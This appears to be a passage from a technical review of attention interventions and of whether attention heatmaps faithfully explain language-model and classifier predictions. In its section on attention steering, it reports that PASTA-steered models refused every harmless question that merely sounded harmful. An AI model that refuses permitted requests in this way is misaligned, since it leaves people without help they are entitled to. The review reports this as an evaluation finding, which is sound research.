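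Sun and colleagues used replay and freezing to connect the decision heads to the persuasive passage. They first copied attention outputs between prompts whose passages named the promoted answer and prompts whose passages did not. This changed the model's choice, mostly when they copied outputs several layers before the decision heads. Replaying the decision heads' altered attention patterns reproduced much of this change, and freezing the patterns suppressed much of it. Including other influential heads from nearby layers usually strengthened both results, so the passage doesn't influence the choice through the decision heads alone.

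Training a small correction to the decision heads' keys raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points on new questions and preserved 95 to 96 per cent of the answers that had been correct without persuasion. The same training on randomly chosen heads in the same layers had a negligible effect.

This is strong evidence that these predictions depend on where a few heads attend, but the selection of examples favours a large effect. The patching experiments on factual questions used only questions that all four models had answered correctly and persuasive appeals that had changed the answer. The chosen option also had to lead the others by at least ten percentage points before and after persuasion. These filters left 277 of 1,179 cases for Llama-3. Multiple-choice questions also suit a copying head, since the possible answers are already in the prompt. Sun and colleagues leave open whether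 the same heads matter when a model writes freely.

Testing one head at a time can also understate the role of attention. In one run, restoring the full outputs of Qwen-3's two decision heads separately gave rises of 28.0 and 36.0 points, while restoring both together gave a rise of 79.7 points. When only one head is restored, the other presumably still copies the wrong option.

### Extra attention to function words

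Dangal and Shakya started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay context along a sentence. If so, giving these tokens more attention should help a model use earlier words. Their strongest bias raised the average attention weight on a function word five tokens back by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139).

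The next table gives the effects on performance in percentage points, where a positive number is an improvement.

| Model | Seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement (at best +0.33) |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.82 at a distance of 15 tokens, −1.53 at 40, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harmful, up to −5.03 at a distance of 10 tokens |

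Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's computation and doesn't drive it. They rightly checked that attention had moved, since a null result would mean little otherwise, but the shift was small. In OPT, the average weight on a function-word token rose by 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points. The total shift was larger because a sentence contains several function words, and an average over all heads could hide bigger shifts in some of them. Even so, the experiment provides little evidence about what a large shift would do.

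They measured the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. They acknowledge that the bias may not have moved attention at those distances. They also call the LLaMA-3B result preliminary because it rests on two seeds. Another reason to doubt that result is that the loss of 5.03 points came with a bias of 0.1, which multiplies a token's unnormalized attention weight by only 1.11. A bias that small seems unlikely to cause such a large loss when one twenty times larger had no clear effect on the 1B model.

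Their explanation is that function words matter through the information in their hidden states, regardless of how much attention they receive. Another experiment, on OPT, gives this some support. They replaced all the prepositions in the stretch of text before a word. For most distances beyond 30 tokens, this lowered the word's probability by about 0.09, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 when they replaced the same number of content words. The model evidently uses prepositions, even though paying slightly more attention to them doesn't help.

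A comparison between models is less convincing. Dangal and Shakya tested whether models could recall a name from earlier in a text despite similar distractors. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above all the distractors in 84.0 per cent of trials, and LLaMA-1B did so in 58.5 per cent. Dangal and Shakya also measured a smaller drop in attention at that distance in OPT (81.7 per cent) than in LLaMA (89.7 per cent). OPT's better recall is therefore what one would expect if attention mattered, although they describe it as the opposite. The two models differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't settle the question.

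### Why the results differ

Attention computes a weighted sum, which explains much of the contrast. As in the recurrent classifiers, the direct effect of a shift is the share of attention that moves, multiplied by the difference in score between the tokens that gain it and those that lose it. For a head, a token's score is what its value vector would add to the answer if the token received all of that head's attention.

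If a decision head moves 0.6 of its attention from the correct option, with a score of 5, to a wrong option, with a score of −5, its support for the correct answer falls by 6, which is enough to reverse most predictions. If another head moves 0.02 of its attention from content words with an average score of 0.5 to function words with an average score of 0.3, its contribution falls by 0.004. These numbers are invented and leave out indirect effects through later layers, but they show why an effect requires both a sizeable shift in attention and tokens that carry different information. The head's output also has to matter for the answer, or all the scores will be close to zero.

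The persuasion experiments met all these conditions. Sun and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the answer, the heads' attention moved between competing options, and each option corresponded to a different letter. Dangal and Shakya weakly pushed every head's attention towards a whole class of tokens, most of which had no particular connection to the word the model had to predict.

Many heads also attend to roughly the same positions in every text, so replacing their weights with an average hardly changes their attention. In 2022, Hassid and colleagues replaced transformers' attention with constant matrices, about 90 per cent of which had a diagonal pattern, in which each token attends mostly to itself or its neighbours. About 40 per cent of the heads put most of their weight on special tokens that mark the beginning of the input or the boundaries between texts. Performance fell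 only modestly in their experiment, but a few heads whose weights depend on the text could still matter a great deal.

An observational study suggests that the content of the attended tokens matters too. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) gave the small model Qwen3.5-4B a tool that always failed, and inserted a message after repeated attempts. One message told the model that the failure wasn't its fault and that it could stop. It received an attention weight of 0.427 in the layer they measured, and the model gave up on 36 per cent of the tasks. The same words in random order received more attention, 0.548, but the model gave up on only 8 per cent, the same rate as with no message. A message can therefore attract a lot of attention without changing how often the model gives up. Santana and Vico did not change any attention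 weights, however, so their results don't show what would happen if attention moved.

### Heavy attention in layers that don't matter

Knockouts of a single, heavily attended token show that the layer can matter more than the amount of attention. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) compressed each long text into a single vector, which they adjusted until an unchanged language model could reproduce the text from it word for word. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold 1,438 tokens on average.

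The vector also lowered Llama's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. Accuracy fell from 61.9 to 40.8 per cent when the vector was placed before the passage, although the passage was still there. The vector attracts 20 to 60 per cent of the attention in some layers, which might explain the drop because it leaves less attention for the passage.

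Tarasov and colleagues tested that explanation by blocking attention to the vector in one layer at a time. Blocking it in the earliest layers made the model much worse at reproducing the text but did not hurt its accuracy on HellaSwag, and if anything slightly improved it. The layers that attended most to the vector were late in the network, but blocking any one of them made no appreciable difference to either task.

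Because a single-layer knockout can miss an effect, they also blocked layers cumulatively. When they started from the first layer, accuracy on HellaSwag returned to normal after the first several of the 32 layers. When they started from the last layer, accuracy stayed low until the blocked layers reached almost to the first layer. They found the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

The late layers' attention to the vector was therefore a by-product of the disruption rather than its cause. The lack of an effect isn't due to a small intervention, since blocking a token that holds 60 per cent of a head's attention multiplies every other weight by 2.5. By the late layers, other tokens have presumably already absorbed the vector's information, and the residual path carries it forward whether or not later heads attend to the vector. A heatmap of the late layers would highlight the token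 that causes the damage but point to the wrong part of the computation.

The vector is a very artificial input, and ordinary words may behave differently. Still, this result adds a condition to the arithmetic above, because a large shift of attention can be irrelevant if it comes after the model has used the information.

### Steering attention towards instructions

Attention steering also moves attention, usually to make a model follow instructions it tends not to follow. It gives chosen parts of the prompt more weight while the model generates its answer. If steering works, at least some predictions depend on how much attention those instructions receive.

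Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, introduce a method called SpotLight, which raises attention to the instructions to roughly a target share in every head. If the instructions hold a share s of a head's attention and the target t is higher, the method multiplies their exponentials by t/s. After the softmax rescales the weights, the new share is

t / (1 − s + t)

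With a target of 0.1, a head that gave the instructions 0.02 of its attention now gives them 0.093. A head that already exceeds the target doesn't change. The increase of 0.073 is much larger than the rise of 0.0018 on a single function word, and it goes to tokens that describe what the output should look like.

IFEval is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. In tests on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, SpotLight increased the share of IFEval prompts on which a model followed every instruction by 5 to 11 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, improved from 45 to 54 per cent. The gains were modest but occurred in every model.

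SpotLight also helped when the highlighted text contained facts. HotpotQA gives a model ten paragraphs, two of which contain what it needs to answer the question. Raising attention to the supporting facts increased the share of exactly correct answers by 2 to 6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the answers depended partly on attention to the relevant passages. It isn't a general way to improve question answering, because someone has to know where the supporting facts are.

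Steering attention can also have unwanted effects. Venkateswaran and Contractor compared SpotLight with PASTA, an older method that applies a fixed bias in selected heads. They told models to refuse harmful requests, then asked harmless questions that sounded harmful. When they used PASTA to highlight the instructions, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every one of these questions.

In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with their own, InstABoost, which adds the same bias to the instruction tokens in all heads. The table shows average success rates for Llama-3-8B on three kinds of task.

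| Method | Adopting a persona | Expressing an emotion | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction without steering | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.625 |
| PASTA | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.560 |
| SpotLight | 0.790 | 0.927 | 0.580 |
| InstABoost | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.625 |

All three methods clearly increased how often the model expressed the requested emotion. None improved question answering, where the drops in score were within the margin of error of about 0.07. This difference makes sense because an instruction to sound sad contains nearly all the information required to follow it, while extra attention to an instruction can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned.

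More attention to an instruction leaves less for everything else. When Guardieiro and colleagues asked a model to define art in a sad tone, SpotLight with a target of 0.2 produced a sad answer about art. With a target of 0.4, the model described its sadness and never answered the question. InstABoost was less prone to this, although its fixed bias can also move a lot of attention. At a multiplier of 19, near the top of the range they tried, an instruction's share of a head's attention would rise from 0.1 to 0.68.

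Choosing heads by what they contribute can produce much larger effects. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which the system's instruction conflicts with the user's, such as one asking for English and the other for French. The model should follow the system's instruction. For each head, they used the attention weights and value vectors to calculate how much each instruction contributed to the next word's score. They then picked the heads in which the user's instruction contributed more.

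In these heads, they enlarged the value vectors of the system's instruction and shrank those of the user's. With no intervention, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system's instruction 6.6 per cent of the time in one set of tests. Adding a sentence that required the model to always follow this instruction raised the rate to 10.8 per cent, while changing the value vectors raised it to 85.6 per cent.

Doubling a token's value vector changes a head's output in the same way as doubling its attention weight with the other weights unchanged. The result therefore fits the account of where attention matters, since the heads attended more to the wrong instruction and the two instructions required incompatible answers. The edit isn't strictly a counterfactual attention test, because the weights in the edited layer don't change and the equivalent weights no longer add up to 1. The result also resembles Serrano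 and Smith's finding in recurrent classifiers that attention combined with the direction of a token's effect is a better guide than attention alone.

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) distinguishes attention steering, which controls which tokens a model attends to, from methods that change the model's knowledge by altering its hidden states. This distinction holds only at the layer where attention is steered, because steering also changes the hidden states in later layers. When steering in all layers improves an answer, we can't tell from that result which layer's attention mattered or whether the final layers used the instruction directly.

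### Attention between reasoning steps

Attention interventions can also help trace how one part of a model's written reasoning affects another. Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before answering, and each step can depend on all the earlier ones. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a method that suppresses attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's word predictions change in each later sentence. The text stays the same, so the experimenter doesn't need to generate new reasoning.

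The paper compares this with two other approaches. One finds sentences that receive unusually heavy attention from all later sentences through certain "receiver" heads. The other replaces a sentence with one of a different meaning, lets the model continue 100 times, and compares the final answers. All three approaches provided evidence that a few sentences have an outsized influence, typically those in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. In this setting, heavily attended sentences and influential ones seem to overlap, whereas attention and influence did not match for the compression vector in the late layers.

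How well an attention intervention ranks reasoning steps depends on how much of the network it covers. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of ranking earlier steps by their importance for a later one. To score a ranking, they deleted up to a fifth of the steps from the text, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how much less likely the later step became. A larger total drop means a higher score. The table gives average scores for four reasoning models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

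| Method of ranking | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing steps from the text | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Masking sentences, as in *Thought Anchors* | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Zeroing attention weights in one layer | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

The single-layer scores are for the best layer and the better of two versions that Wei and colleagues tried. This method sets the weights on a step to zero in one layer, then estimates the prediction with a much smaller network instead of running the remaining layers. It takes little compute, but it misses any influence that passes through attention in other layers. The scores are therefore low because the method covers so little of the computation, and they are poor evidence that reasoning models don't depend on attention to earlier steps.

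The advantage of removing steps over masking them is harder to interpret because the scoring procedure also removes steps from the text, which favors a method that measures importance the same way. On a set of logic puzzles, the advantage nearly disappeared, and for Qwen3-8B masking scored slightly higher (292.4 against 291.7).

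## What do changed and unchanged predictions show about faithfulness?

In the film review with "waste", moving the attention to "was" leaves the probability at 0.01. It takes a further argument to conclude from this that the original heatmap is unfaithful:

1. With the hidden states held fixed, a second set of weights gives almost the same output as the original set.
2. The second heatmap is a very different explanation from the original.
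3. If an explanation of an output is faithful, no very different explanation fits that output equally well.
4. So the original heatmap is not a faithful explanation of the output.

Jain and Wallace come close to making this argument, though they don't set it out in these steps. They regard alternative attention weights that don't change the prediction as equally plausible explanations. The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

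Experiments show that the output stays almost the same, and this is the best supported of the three claims. Its main weakness is that when the model is very confident, the weighted sum can change a lot while the output stays within the tolerance.

It is less certain that the second heatmap is a very different explanation, because the JSD measures only how much weight has moved. Wiegreffe and Pinter point to the question-answering examples that Jain and Wallace printed, in which the adversarial attention moved to another occurrence of the correct word. The JSD is high in such a case, but few readers would say the explanation had changed.

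Most of the dispute is about the remaining premise, the exclusivity requirement. In their closing discussion, Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention need not be the only explanation, but they say this depends on what "explanation" means. If it means a plausible account, exclusivity is irrelevant, and people have to judge the heatmaps. If it means showing which tokens were responsible for the output, they accept the requirement as well defined. They add that if a model can produce several diverse sets of weights for the same prediction, analysing its attention doesn't reveal how it got from input to output. The two papers' positions are therefore closer than their titles suggest, though they still differ on whether a trained model has to be able to produce the alternative weights.

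### Two sufficient pieces of evidence

The exclusivity requirement is too strict when a text contains the same evidence twice. For example, three tokens might have class scores of 3, 3 and −1 and attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The weighted sum is 2.6, and the first token supplies 2.4 of it. Swapping the first two weights leaves the output unchanged, so neither heatmap counts as faithful under this requirement. Yet the original heatmap correctly shows that the first token contributed most of this output, even though the second could have replaced it.

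Whether a heatmap is good enough depends on what the reader wants to use it for. Suppose a moderation filter blocks a comment that contains two insults, and the heatmap highlights one. The writer deletes the highlighted insult, but the filter still blocks the comment. The heatmap showed where the evidence came from, but it didn't help the writer predict what would change the decision.

Jain and Wallace call such explanations sufficient but not exhaustive. They would prefer a model to highlight all the plausible explanations, though they grant that others may find a sufficient one reasonable. In the example, weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 would highlight both tokens. But these weights also give a weighted sum of 2.6, so training to reduce prediction error would not favor the more informative heatmap.

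Moving the large weight to the third token does change this prediction, so an adversarial search that finds one set of different weights with the same output is weak evidence that the output doesn't depend on attention. Many shuffles that all leave the output unchanged are much stronger evidence, provided some of them move the large weight to tokens that don't carry the same information.

The "was" example is a bigger problem for the heatmap than ordinary repetition, because the encoder probably just copied the first piece of evidence into another hidden state. The original heatmap may then correctly show which hidden state contributed most to the weighted sum, but a reader who treats it as a ranking of words will misjudge how much the prediction depended on the model attending to "waste".

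### When a change is only damage

A prediction may change when attention is moved only because the network handles unfamiliar weights badly, so the change doesn't establish that the heatmap is faithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for tests that replace words with zeros, random tokens or arbitrary masks. The measured effect then reflects how the model extrapolates, which may have little to do with the role of the missing word.

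The forecasting model in *CVTA*, tested on intensive-care patient data, shows how large this problem can be. *CVTA* calls the model's attention weights faithful because erasing the three most-attended variables raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while erasing the three least-attended changed it by about −0.00001.

However, the rise is far too large to come from lost information alone. The model adds two attention-based corrections to each variable's last observed value. Its normal error on this dataset is 0.00226, compared with 0.00273 for repeating the last value, so the corrections reduce the error by about 0.0005. Erasing the top three variables raises the error by nearly 90 times that amount, to about 16 times the error from repeating the last value. The model would have done much better by making no corrections, so the rescaled weights must be producing badly wrong ones.

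The size of the intervention probably contributes to how much the error rises. In one of the paper's creatinine forecasts, the top three variables receive 91 per cent of the attention, so erasing them multiplies every other weight by 11. In a lactate forecast, the top three receive about half, so erasing them only doubles the other weights. Across the dataset, the same test raised the error to 4.5 times its normal level for creatinine and 1.8 times for lactate.

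The result shows that the forecasts depend on the attention weights, since changing the weights ruined them. It is much weaker evidence that the highlighted variables contain the information behind a good forecast. The comparison with the bottom three variables adds little, because erasing tiny weights was bound to have little effect.

### Is changing attention a surgical intervention?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, make a more general objection that would rule out conclusions from both changed and unchanged predictions. They start from the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, in which an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different, and evidence for it comes from interventions. Each intervention must be surgical, meaning that it changes one variable while the other relevant causes stay fixed.

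They agree that the attention experiments attempt this kind of causal reasoning, but deny that the interventions are surgical. Attention is one part of a larger system, and its input comes from many earlier calculations. In their view, some of the variables that matter lie outside the attention layer, and the experiments don't hold them all constant. They conclude that attention weights alone can never causally explain a model's behaviour, and they call the stories people build on those weights "causal fake news".

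The objection doesn't fit the computation in the recurrent classifiers, which has three steps:

h = Enc(x)

α = Attn(h)

ŷ = Dec(h, α)

Here x is the text, h is all the hidden states, α is the attention weights, and ŷ is the prediction. The hidden states affect the prediction both directly and through the weights. A counterfactual attention test replaces the computed weights with ones the experimenter chose, then computes the prediction from the same h. Jain and Wallace's pseudocode includes a comment that h is not changed. Because only the weights change, any difference in the prediction must come from them.

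Grimsley and colleagues illustrate surgical intervention with a simple system in which A affects both B and C, and B also affects C. The hidden states (A), attention weights (B) and prediction (C) have this structure. Isolating the effect of B on C requires holding A fixed, as the attention tests do.

Changing one head's attention in a transformer also changes the layers after it. Woodward's condition, as philosophers usually state it, allows this. The intervention must not reach the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable of interest, but variables between the cause and the outcome may respond. Otherwise nobody could show by experiment that a drug lowers blood pressure by relaxing the arteries. The changes in later layers support the objection only under the stricter view of Grimsley and colleagues, who hold that a cause which acts only through intermediate variables resists surgical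 intervention.

Another objection is that changing selected weights doesn't change the output smoothly, especially in classification. In the two-class formula, the probability does change smoothly with the weights, and only the predicted label jumps. Even if the output did jump, the weights could still cause the change, just as flipping a switch causes a light to come on.

Two of their other points are more convincing. An unintuitive explanation is not necessarily wrong, so the heatmap that highlights "was" might correctly describe what the model would use if it attended there. They also recommend non-causal explanations, including mathematical ones. The arithmetic of the weighted sum is a good example, because it explains why a 179-token review has so many equivalent weightings without tracing causes.

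The pragmatic theory of explanation fits the attention tests well. It holds that an explanation answers a why-question relative to a set of alternatives. The answer to "Why did the model call this review negative?" may depend on whether the alternative is attention to "the" or attention to "awful". Researchers who run an attention test therefore need to report which alternatives they tried.

### What the direct effect leaves out

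Because the test holds the hidden states fixed, it measures only the direct effect of the weights. A word in the text can influence the prediction both by changing the hidden states and, through them, by changing the weights.

Suppose a review contains "not good" and one neutral word, with class scores of −1, −3 and 0 and weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Replacing "not" with "so" changes the scores to 0, 3 and 0 and the weights to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Combining each set of scores with each set of weights gives these probabilities of a positive review.

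| | Weights from "not good" | Weights from "so good" |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores from "not good" | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Class scores from "so good" | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Replacing the word raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.92, while changing only the attention weights lowers it to 0.08. Almost all of the word's influence comes through the class scores, so an attention test would detect very little of it.

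In the paired-text models that Vashishth and colleagues studied, the second text could affect the classifier only through the attention weights, so changing the weights captured all of that text's influence on the prediction.

Jain and Wallace suspect that this gap between words and hidden states is the main problem with heatmaps for recurrent models.

### Other tests of faithfulness

Tests that remove words from the text, and run the whole model again, capture both kinds of influence. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two such measures in 2020. Let r be the words that an explanation selects, and let p be the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Then

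comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without r)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the selected words weakens the prediction. It has a sufficiency score near zero or below, because the selected words support the prediction on their own. An attention heatmap doesn't select words, so the experimenter must first choose a cut-off, such as the top 10 per cent of words by attention weight.

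Sufficiency and comprehensiveness distinguish the kinds of explanation that the exclusivity dispute conflates. This simplified example applies both measures at the attention layer to the tokens with class scores of 3, 3 and −1, rescaling the weights each time. If the explanation includes only the first token, sufficiency is −0.02, which is excellent, but comprehensiveness is only 0.20. If it includes the first two, sufficiency stays at −0.02 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.66. Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean that an explanation includes one good reason but omits another.

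Removing words can also damage the input. A few isolated words do not make a normal review, so the model may respond to the broken text as well as to the missing evidence.

Deletion curves repeat the removal step by step, as Serrano and Smith did with attention weights. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, use them to evaluate image classifiers. They set pixels to zero in order of importance and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. For an insertion curve, they start from a blank image and restore the pixels in the same order. They call their heatmaps attention, but compute them from gradients using Grad-CAM. The area under the deletion curve was 39 per cent smaller, and the area under the insertion curve 35.3 per cent larger, for models trained to concentrate on the object in each image than for models trained on rougher guidance about where to look.

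Both changes suggest that the heatmaps are more faithful, but they come from comparing differently trained models. Confidence could fall faster because the heatmap ranks the pixels better, or because the model handles missing pixels less well. Removing pixels from each model's input in random order would help separate these explanations. Serrano and Smith avoided this problem by comparing several rankings within one model.

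Agreement between attention weights and gradients is easier to measure but harder to interpret. The next table shows the agreement (Kendall's τ) that Jain and Wallace found in LSTM models, alongside the accuracy that models lost when Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights.

| Dataset | Agreement with gradients | Agreement with word deletion | Accuracy lost after shuffling (points) |
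|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 5.1 |
| SNLI | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.44 | 41.0 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 54.8 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 67.8 |

Attention weights agree least with gradients on the two question-answering tasks, where the predictions depend most on attention. The two studies trained separate models, but that is unlikely to explain such a contrast. The arbitrary ranking of irrelevant words can lower τ, the measure of agreement, even when a model depends heavily on attending to one particular word. Input length can't fully explain the low agreement, because the bAbI inputs average only eight tokens. Low agreement with gradients is therefore poor evidence that a prediction doesn't depend on attention.

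Other explanation methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks that found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They argue that asking which method is correct usually makes little sense, because each defines importance under different assumptions, such as what replaces a missing feature. This somewhat weakens the case against attention. But in Jain and Wallace's LSTM models, gradients and deletion still agreed with each other better than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

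In 2022, Liu and colleagues proposed a faithfulness violation test, which checks whether the features that an explanation marks as important support the prediction or count against it. Attention weights don't contain this information. In the earlier example with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, erasing the second token raises the probability of the predicted class from 0.56 to 0.69, so that token counts against the prediction despite its high weight. Shuffling the weights and recording the TVD can't reveal this either, because the TVD measures the size of a change but not its direction.

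### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues bring these concerns together in a definition with two conditions. The first is agreement, which requires the explanation to predict what an intervention will do. If Δ is the observed change in the model's score for an answer and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation implies, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for some chosen tolerance ξ. The second is validity, which requires the interventions to be of a kind the model met in training, or that its training otherwise prepared it for.

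Attention weights alone generally fail the agreement condition. For example, three tokens with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 can have class scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, or of 3, 0 and −1. Erasing the first token and rescaling the other weights changes the weighted sum of the scores by −0.12 in the first case and −2.8 in the second. Because both cases have the same weights, any rule that uses only the weights must predict the same change for both. The best single prediction, −1.46, is off by 1.34 in both cases.

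For a classifier with one attention layer and a linear output, an explanation that prints each token's class score next to its weight can predict both changes exactly, so it would easily meet the agreement condition. In a transformer, later layers process the attention output further, so the weights and scores give only part of the effect.

Validity is harder to achieve for attention tests than for tests that mask words. Madsen and colleagues' language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens, so masking a word gives it the kind of input it was trained on. This definition of validity suits models trained that way. Ordinary classifiers, however, are never trained with attention weights set from outside. Training them on such weights would make the test valid, but only for the retrained model. Pattern patching comes closer to validity without retraining, because it uses weights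 that the same head produced on a similar input.

A test that fails the validity condition can still be informative. When the output layer is a simple formula, we can calculate its response to any set of weights exactly, so we can tell whether the output depends on the weights even when they are unfamiliar. The condition matters more when someone wants to infer from a changed prediction that the highlighted tokens contained the relevant information.

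Madsen and colleagues also ask whether a variable's human-readable label describes it fully. They imagine a variable labelled "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. An explanation could predict exactly the effect of changing the variable, and the label would still mislead. The words in an attention heatmap are similar labels for hidden states. For example, "was" is an incomplete label for a hidden state that contains the opinion expressed in the whole review.

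*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, the study of faked speech, checks agreement more loosely, by comparing rankings. Its detector combines hand-designed acoustic measurements with a pretrained speech network. Six groups of measurements attend to 13 layers of that network, so the heatmap shows layers instead of the words a text heatmap would show. The study removed one layer at a time from the attention calculation and measured how much the error rate rose.

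The correlation between attention and harm was 0.62 (p = 0.03) for replayed recordings of real speech and −0.28 (p = 0.35) for synthetic speech. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only 13 layers. The approximate 95 per cent intervals are 0.1 to 0.9 for replayed speech and −0.7 to 0.3 for synthetic speech. The result for replayed speech is modest evidence that the map is faithful, and the result for synthetic speech leaves the question open, as noted in the study.

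Another experiment in the study suggests a reason for the difference. Setting the whole output of the attention calculation to zero raised the error rate from 2.00 to 2.76 per cent for replayed speech, but lowered it from 2.19 to 1.52 per cent for synthetic speech, so attention was making the detector slightly worse at recognising synthetic speech. A heavily attended layer could therefore strongly influence the detector's decisions even if removing it didn't raise the error rate. The change in error rate measures whether a layer is useful, whereas a faithful explanation has to show what the output depended on, including harmful influences.

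The intervention also doesn't completely remove a layer. The study sets the layer's key and value vectors to zero. In its formula, a zero key gives a relevance score of zero, which softmax still turns into a positive weight. The layer therefore keeps a share of the attention but contributes nothing, and the detector probably wasn't trained with such a layer. Neighbouring layers also contain overlapping information, so removing one at a time can understate its importance. The study proposes removing adjacent layers in blocks. It would also help to give the removed layer a weight of exactly zero and to record how much the detector's score rises or falls for each recording. The current correlations compare averages over many recordings, so even the result for replayed speech doesn't show that the heatmap for any one recording is faithful.
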